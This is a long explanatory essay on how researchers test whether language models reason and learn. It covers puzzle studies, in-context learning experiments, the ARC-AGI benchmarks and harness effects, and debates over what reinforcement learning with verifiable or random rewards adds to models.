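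Later tests support parts of both accounts. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and co-authors let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that the length of the answer mattered less. The models still struggled at around 8 disks. But when the researchers removed the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs.

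Elliot Meyerson and co-authors then solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system asked a language model for one move at a time and accepted an answer only when it had a clear lead in a vote among repeated attempts. The prompt contained the procedure, so the model did not have to discover it. But the experiment shows that a model can apply a rule reliably for over a million moves if the surrounding software catches its mistakes.

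The original puzzles are therefore better evidence that models carry out methods unreliably than that they lack them. Quanta Magazine notes that soon after the Apple paper, reasoning models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Those problems need ingenuity, but their proofs are a few pages long, so a model can solve them without getting hundreds of moves in a row right. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on their puzzles, and many people would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 255 written moves.

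### Predicting choices without instructions

Researchers can also remove the information needed to answer a question. If a model still does well, it must be relying on something else. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tried this with Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's training data contained more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people.

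In one of these experiments, participants see trees with different amounts of leaves and branches, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. They use the points they get to learn which trees grow best in which garden. Centaur normally receives the instructions and a record of the participant's earlier choices. Liu and Ding removed the instructions in one version and replaced them with an order to always output J in another. In a third version, they removed everything except the participant's key presses.

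Liu and Ding tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. It still predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models on all four when it was given no instructions or the misleading instruction. It did so on two when given only the key presses. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

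The results show that accurate predictions are poor evidence of understanding instructions. But Centaur did better with the original instructions in every case, so it made some use of them. Removing them also left a lot of information about the task, because the record still described each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed. The misleading order is a doubtful test for the same reason. If the record shows that a participant has pressed I several times, the participant is evidently not following an order to press J, and a good predictor should ignore the order.

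Live Science points out that Liu and Ding also did not address Centaur's success with participants who were not in its training data. That success rules out simple recall of individual people's choices, but Centaur could still be relying on habits that many people share. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the critique does not refute the wider project but does "shift the burden of proof". Testing psychologists on the same task would help here as well. If they could also predict the choices from the record alone, Centaur's success without instructions would not be evidence of a shortcut peculiar to language models.

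## Whether models can learn a new task from the prompt

A model that copes with an altered question may only be applying a method it learned in training. To learn a new task, it would have to pick up a new rule from the prompt alone. Since GPT-3 in 2020, researchers have known that a few worked examples in the prompt often make a model much better at a task. The examples might teach the model the task, or only show it which of its existing skills to use. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls the first possibility task learning and the second task recognition.

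### True, random and invented labels

Suppose a prompt gives labels for four film reviews and asks for the label of a fifth. Here are three versions of the prompt:

| Review | True labels | Random labels | Invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delight from start to finish | positive | negative | dax |
| Dull and far too long | negative | negative | wug |
| I laughed all evening | positive | positive | dax |
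| I left halfway through | negative | positive | wug |
| The best film this year | ? | ? | ? |

The random labels don't show which reviews are favourable. A model can still answer "positive", because the reviews and the two label words make it obvious that the task is to judge sentiment, which it learned to do in training. With the invented labels, the model also has to learn from the examples that "dax" goes with praise.

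Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples each and replaced the true labels with random ones. This lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. For some models, even labels that were always wrong preserved more than 90% of the benefit of having examples. Other parts of the prompt often mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.

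Psychologists use similar controls with animals. Quanta Magazine reports that Mitchell wants to adapt their methods to AI, and mentions her example of a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse was reacting to its questioners' body language and failed when they did not know the answer. In the equivalent test, Min and colleagues' models did well without the information they were supposed to be learning from, which was as revealing as the horse's failure.

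Most of those models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the result changes with size. Pan and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, Llama and OPT families on 16 sets of classification tasks, using true labels, random labels, and meaningless labels newly assigned for each prompt. Accuracy with random labels was about the same for small and large models and did not improve with more examples, while accuracy with meaningless labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless labels as with true ones.

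Large models therefore learn something from the prompt, but very little in this test. Two labels can be matched to two meanings in only two ways, so a model that has recognised a sentiment task needs only one more bit of information. Even four labels allow only 24 assignments, or 4.6 bits. Pan and colleagues concede that the models may be matching the examples to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Increasing model size and adding examples also helped less on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

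Theory suggests that task recognition should be common. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a model whose pretraining text is a mixture of many tasks can efficiently pick up one of them from a prompt, mostly by identifying it. Recognising a known task and learning a new one may also compete. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities did so during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

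### Functions that a model cannot have stored

Researchers can give a model much more than a few bits of new information by inventing a function for every prompt. Suppose a function multiplies each of two inputs by a fixed weight and adds the results, and the prompt shows that (2, 1) gives 4 and (1, 1) gives 1. The weights must be 3 and −2, so (5, 2) gives 11.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg and co-authors trained a transformer from scratch on prompts that each contained examples of a different randomly drawn linear function of 20 inputs. Finding a function's 20 weights takes 20 examples, and the network's error on new functions fell almost to zero after about that many. It did nearly as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem.

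The network could not have done this by looking up a similar function from its training. It had trained on at most 32 million functions, and even the closest one would have given an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1. With 40 examples, the network's error was below 0.001.

A transformer can learn 20 new numbers from a prompt, but it had already trained on millions of functions of the same kind and only had to work out from the prompt which one it was facing. The difference between recognition and learning is therefore a matter of degree. If the family of tasks a model has learned is broad enough, recognising a member of it amounts to what anyone would call learning.

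Adrian de Wynter reached a similar conclusion in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025). He argued that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. In his tests, accuracy depended less on the model and the prompt's wording when the prompt contained many examples. But accuracy varied widely between formally similar tasks, and it fell when the test cases differed from the examples. He concluded that models learn from prompts but have a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

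### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way to account for prior practice in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain almost any level of skill by supplying enough data or building in enough knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, for a given level of skill:

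intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

If two systems become equally good at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A system that already knew a nearly identical game would get less credit for learning this one.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to apply this definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so specialist knowledge should not help.

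Models have nearly mastered the second version, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

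ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% is probably above the human average, although it comes from a different set of games.

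### Remembering what the game has taught

In July, OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 7.8% to the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and stores its notes. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

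OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. ARC Prize now reports results with both its standard harness, which lets the model choose notes to carry forward, and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the reasoning and uses summaries. Astra's scores and the cost of each run were:

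| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

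The effect of the harness is also evidence that the model learns during the game, though TNW treats it as a reason to give the model less credit. Astra did much worse when the harness discarded its reasoning, as a person would if they forgot every thought after each move. If Astra had simply recognised each game from its training, it would have done almost as well without that reasoning. The large drop suggests that the reasoning contained something Astra had found out by playing.

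Astra's notes support this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they moved and what it planned to do. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed the next changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added rules for fighting and for moving patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

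### New learning, practice or search

Astra completed levels with relatively few moves in the games themselves, rather than by trying huge numbers of them until something worked. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when the models won.

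This comparison has two weaknesses. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, so people may have tried things out instead of thinking first. Astra also received each screen as text, which gives exact positions. But neither weakness easily explains how a player could finish a game in so few moves without understanding it.

Astra may still search in its reasoning by imagining many sequences of moves before making one. But this search depends on learning, because Astra must first work out how the game responds to each move. Longer reasoning also made little difference in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none.

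The runs were expensive, though. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or less than $18 per game. At that rate, the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have covered more than 1,000 games played by people, far more than the test contains. Chollet's definition is based on experience and prior knowledge, not money, so Astra can be an efficient learner in his sense despite the cost.

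Practice on similar games is a more serious alternative. ARC Prize does not publish the games behind its official scores, so models can't have trained on copies from the web. The games do reach companies' servers during testing, which is why ARC Prize calls them "semi-private". But anyone can play the 25 public games, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones for reinforcement learning. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had probably also trained on the older ARC puzzles. In 2025, ARC Prize's testers noticed that it used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

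Even with such practice, Astra would still have had to discover the rules of games it had never seen, just as Garg's network had to find new weights. But the practice would lower its learning efficiency under Chollet's formula, which divides by all relevant experience, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. People also bring years of experience, including with video games. The high score is good evidence that Astra can learn new games from few actions, but it does not establish that Astra learns as efficiently as people by Chollet's formula, because outsiders don't know how much relevant practice it had.

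Other developers have reported big gains from better software. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is weaker evidence than Astra's result, because outsiders normally have only the public games to test on and can adjust their software to do well on them. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in its contest for ARC-AGI-3 programs found that results on the public games predicted the official ranking poorly.

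ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, regards Astra as a major advance. In a statement that OpenAI published at the launch, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised how efficiently the model learns new environments. But the announcement, which Chollet reviewed, does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games are small and closed, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Astra's learning is also temporary. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

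### A test that ranks older models above newer ones

*SuperARC*, a test published by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues in Nature Communications in June 2026, seems to contradict the ARC results. They argue that intelligence means finding a short program or formula that generates the data, because such a program also predicts what comes next. Hector Zenil of King's College London, who led the work, compares this in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) to the history of science, in which a few laws replaced long lists of observations.

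The researchers gave models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They sorted the correct answers into three kinds. An answer might simply print the sequence, or list the positions of the ones (2, 3 and 5 for 0110100), or give a genuine formula. The score is:

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model gave a genuine formula, ρ₂ the share for which it listed positions, and ρ₃ the share for which it printed the sequence. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how simple the model's answers of that kind were compared with the sequences. A model can score at most 0.1 if it only lists positions and 0.01 if it only prints the sequences.

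ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, at 0.042. GPT-4o mini scored 0.008, while ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around human abilities. Zenil told Nautilus that developers are optimising their models for such tests.

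The scores do not support that conclusion. ChatGPT-4.5 listed positions for every sequence, which the paper describes as involving no abstraction, and GPT-4o mini printed every sequence. Neither found a genuine formula, nor did the newer models, so the ranking shows only that the older models gave correct but trivial answers. Any current model can copy out a short string, so the 15 of 28 models that got every answer wrong probably either tried to find a real formula and failed, or were affected by a problem with the prompt or the marking.

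Penalising printed answers also conflicts with the theory behind the test. The shortest program for a random sequence is usually one that prints it, and the study's binary sequences include random ones. A model that prints one of these gives the best possible answer but earns at most a hundredth of the credit for a formula.

The perfect score in the ranking belongs to the researchers' own method, which they say would reach it "by design". They also left sequences of ordinary whole numbers out of the main ranking, and the models did much better on those. They think the models had memorised formulas for familiar sequences. That may be right, but the scores alone don't show whether a model memorised a formula or worked it out.

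King's College London presented the findings as evidence that current models are far from general intelligence. Zenil is less negative. He told Nautilus that people who expect pattern matching and more data to produce intelligence were more right than he had believed, and that models can do some basic abstract reasoning.

### Inferring hidden programs

Zenil's next test is much more informative about learning from a prompt. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) show a model what a hidden program does to several strings of zeros and ones, then ask what the program would do to another string. The programs use a language with only five instructions, so they could run every valid program of up to 13 instructions, about 86 million in all, and calculate how an ideal learner would answer.

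The ideal learner keeps every program that fits the examples and gives more weight to shorter ones. In the simplest version, a program with n instructions has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ:

P(answer) = weight of fitting programs that give this answer / weight of all fitting programs

Suppose three programs fit the examples. One has three instructions and outputs 0, and the other two have five instructions and output 1. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, so the probability of 0 is two-thirds. If the next example rules out the short program, the answer is certain to be 1.

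The ideal learner was right 98% of the time after four examples and always right after five. The models averaged 62% after eight, but many were small. The best model answered 92% correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% correctly. On tasks they solved, models typically needed about two and a half times as many examples as the ideal learner. They did learn, though slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the zeros recent models scored on the earlier test.

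The errors suggest that models also fall back on copying. About 41% of the wrong answers repeated an output from one of the examples, and after eight examples the share was 70%.

Ozelim and Zenil also compared the models' probabilities with the ideal learner's, and 45 of 46 models did worse than a program that treats every next symbol as equally likely. This finding is weaker than the one about accuracy. The prompt did not tell the models which programming language was involved or that shorter programs were more likely, so a sensible learner could have started from different assumptions. When models continued a string, most of the disagreement was about where the string would end, and how the researchers had selected the strings made the ideal learner's predictions unreliable there.

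Models also lost correct answers when they saw more examples, about one for every two tasks they gained. The ideal learner lost one for every nine and always recovered. In 24% of cases where a model had solved a task at some point, its answer after eight examples was wrong. All the examples were accurate, so more of them should not have caused lasting errors. As in the standard ARC harness, part of the cause may be that a model has to infer the rule again from each longer prompt, without its earlier reasoning, and can miss a rule it had already found.

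## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

A model keeps what it learns from a prompt only while that prompt is in its context window. Reinforcement learning has lasting effects because it changes the model's parameters. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

### How the training works

The main method for mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight, which differ because it picks its tokens at random. The program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

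In GRPO, a widely used version, the training program then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. GRPO also rescales these numbers by how much the scores vary. Finally, the program adjusts the parameters to make tokens in the successful attempts more likely and tokens in the failed ones less likely.

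If a model attempts a problem eight times and every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but for a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is below 0.1%.

In pretraining, and in later training on worked examples, a model learns to imitate existing text. In reinforcement learning, it trains on its own attempts, and the checker accepts any route to the right answer, so the model can in principle do better than any example it has seen. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players in 2017 without using any human games. NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that small models learn a lot from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, but need large-scale reinforcement learning to surpass that model.

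AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so everything it could do came from reinforcement learning. A language model already has abilities from pretraining when reinforcement learning begins, which makes it much harder to tell what reinforcement learning has added.

### Giving the base model more attempts

One test is whether the base model could already solve the same problems if it had enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

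pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, because the chance of failing every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.006.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on single attempts, but when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems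 solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Training can raise a model's single-attempt score but lower its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, if it concentrates the model's attempts on fewer approaches. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves 50 of them 80% of the time and never solves the other 50. Its single-attempt score has risen from 2% to 40%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 50%.

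With hundreds of attempts, a model may also guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on school mathematics problems they rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

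Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but does not give them fundamentally new ways to reason. Their results are good evidence about the training runs they examined, but the conclusion depends on what counts as an existing ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but the ability to solve the whole problem is new for practical purposes.

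### Longer training and combined skills

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that such studies had stopped training too early and used too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed to solve even with many attempts, including a type absent from the training problems. It improved most where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model's advantage still shrank or disappeared when both models were given many attempts.

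Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University also think the set-up matters. They report that if the training problems are narrow, the model can write only short responses, and the only reward is for a correct final answer, reinforcement learning can succeed merely by sharpening what the base model already does.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used invented tasks to control what the model knew beforehand. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. One removes repeated letters, turning "aabb" into "ab". Another puts marks around each letter, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned each function separately. It then practised applying two functions in a row, and was told only whether its answers were right or wrong. The test problems used functions that had not appeared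 in this second stage.

After reinforcement learning on problems with only two functions, the model's accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model reached about 90% on those but stayed near zero on problems with three or more. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function problems also did little to improve accuracy on the longer ones.

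On the harder problems, the trained model kept its lead even when both models had many attempts. Yuan and colleagues therefore call Yue and colleagues' conclusion a "reranking illusion". If a base model can already solve most of a test's problems within a few hundred attempts, the test can reveal little new skill.

Later experiments support this. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on an artificial grammar. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but afterward it could solve them within 16. Reinforcement learning first strengthened the individual steps and then joined them into shorter procedures, much as in the 20-step example.

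*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result with ordinary mathematics and larger models. Models were trained on pairs of problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and then tested on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after reinforcement learning on pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

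### When the training fails to combine skills

A model that has the component skills may still not learn to combine them through reinforcement learning alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to chain three to five calculations through reinforcement learning only if they had first seen worked examples that chained two. Without those examples they did not improve, even though they could do each calculation. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored below 3% on chains of four string functions. Training on worked examples first raised the score to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

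The eight-attempt calculation probably explains much of the disagreement, because a model that almost never succeeds earns almost no rewards to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before this training, so it presumably solved two-function problems often enough to earn rewards.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) gives a general account of this. A model that sometimes finds complete solutions can learn to find them reliably through reinforcement learning. A model that has the component skills but almost never combines them correctly may first need worked examples of combinations. A model that lacks the component skills needs more ordinary training. Qu's experiments used three small models and artificial tasks, but they showed the same failure. Models that had mastered every component did not improve when they never produced a complete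 solution.

On this account, Yue and Yuan can both be right about their own experiments. It is also less optimistic than Yuan's result alone, because it implies that a new ability depends on a path of easier successes. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, shows what happens without such a path. After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on skills they had practised separately. They usually failed problems that combined two of those skills, and their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

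### Gains from random rewards

A reward that has nothing to do with the right answer can't teach a model mathematics. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that such rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and gained:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
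|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards were random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90%. They suggest that the training drew out a useful habit from pretraining. But if the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score only to about 58%. That rise is less than half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too.

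According to a later version of *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, typically to a fifth of its starting value in either direction. Once a token rises past its upper limit, only downward pushes count, and once it falls past its lower limit, only upward pushes count. For a token that starts at 50%, the limits are 60% and 40%, and random pushes roughly cancel out. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so its upward pushes are never blocked. Its downward pushes are still blocked below the lower limit, so the model becomes more confident in what it already preferred.

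Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen was becoming more confident in memorised answers. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer test from May 2025, neither model completed any problems. Wu and colleagues also found that the chat format used in the experiments had lowered Qwen's starting score, so part of its apparent gain came from getting used to the format.

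They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards brought no reliable gain. This supports contamination as an explanation, but the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in being long calculations with decimal answers, where a habit such as writing code that the model can't run may help less.

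More recent results suggest that random rewards can work without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, a version of OLMo 2 improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on separate test questions. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Random tokens and random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the competing explanations and considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

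The random-reward results show that a large gain after reinforcement learning need not involve any new ability. Correct rewards may still add some, as Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment suggests. The random-reward results also complicate Yue and colleagues' comparison, which relied heavily on Qwen models and included MATH-500, because a base model that has memorised answers may produce them if it has enough attempts. However, contamination is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found it with Llama and on recent programming problems.

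### Why checkable rewards could make abilities uneven

Reinforcement learning needs a checker that can judge a huge number of attempts quickly and accurately. Mathematics problems have answer keys, programs have tests, and Lean can check formal proofs. It is much harder to check whether a legal strategy is wise, and the results of a business plan may take years to appear. Kambhampati uses this difference to explain the quick progress in mathematics and programming. It also fits the useless designs models produced when METR asked them for new evaluations.

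But models are still weak at some skills that would be easy to check. A program could generate music from a score, give a model the recording and compare the model's transcription with the score. Yet agents in the Remote Labor Index could not transcribe music. Checkable rewards make rapid progress possible, but developers also have to build the training tasks and give the model suitable tools. This favours skills that developers consider valuable, such as programming.

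Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this problem is much deeper than a shortage of checkers. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the data to let them practise most things.

Reading about a task is usually a poor substitute for doing it. Programming is an exception, because a program is itself text, so a model that predicts code is practising programming. Most other work leaves behind only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He thinks a more efficient learner would not solve the problem, because the relevant records do not exist for most tasks.

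Reed also doubts that companies could simulate the missing practice. A simulator needs an accurate way to judge success, and automatic graders already make mistakes. He says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. In markets, success also depends on what customers want, which may become clear only when someone offers them a product. Reed concludes that AI systems will have to learn most skills by doing real work throughout the economy, so automating AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence in every field.

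As evidence that current training is piecemeal, Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement-learning tasks and describes an engineer spending a week on each one to correct a single failure in a leading model. It would be strange to spend money this way if skills transferred easily. But developers might also pay for such tasks to reach useful products sooner, or because they hope that many narrow tasks will together produce a general skill, as Amodei expects. Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

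### How far trained skills transfer

The opposing view is that practice on checkable tasks teaches habits that are useful elsewhere, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and trying another approach after a failure. A model with these habits would need much less practice in each new field.

Yuan and colleagues ran the clearest controlled test. After their model had practised combining string functions, they tested it on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. The model had learned basic Countdown skills but had never practised combining them. Its accuracy on three-number problems rose to 35%. The practice with strings had evidently taught it something about combining steps that also applied to numbers.

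This transfer worked only when the model already had the basic skills for the new task, so the result is compatible with much of what Reed says. Practice in mathematics might help a model write a legal argument, because pretraining text contains many complete ones. It would help less with a negotiation if the model had read advice on negotiating but few transcripts of real negotiations.

Transfer can be uneven even within one kind of task. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and new arrangements of the steps, but remained weak at expressions with most of the work nested on the right, such as 20 − (12 ÷ (1 + 3)). *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills,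 while practising the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks. Developers who want broad ability may therefore get more from long, varied tasks than from training each skill separately.

All these experiments test transfer between tasks that a program can check. For current systems, it matters more whether such practice also improves work that no program can grade, and the evidence on that is indirect. Mertens and colleagues found steady improvement across a wide range of written work, which is what transfer would produce. But companies also train models on human judgements of such work and rarely disclose how much, so the improvement could have come from direct practice. METR's results suggest that any transfer is far from complete, since by November 2026 models had become very good at tasks with checkable answers but still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

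## How much data and practice models need compared with people

BabyLM is a yearly contest in training language models on little text. Its organisers treat 100 million words as a human-sized amount (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). A child who takes in 21,000 words a day reaches that total at about 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Tokens are shorter than words, so this is roughly 110,000 times as many words as the BabyLM amount. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read it all.

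### What the ratio leaves out

Children also learn from what they see. Kristin Koch and co-authors estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, a child awake for 11 hours a day receives about 72 TB through one eye by age four, slightly more than the 60 TB that 15 trillion tokens take up. But most of this is repetition, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well, so sight can't explain how children learn language from so few words.

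Adding pictures has not helped small language models much either. Choshen and colleagues report that none of the 2025 BabyLM entries trained on images beat the organisers' baseline models. This is weak evidence about children, because a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for seeing and handling things.

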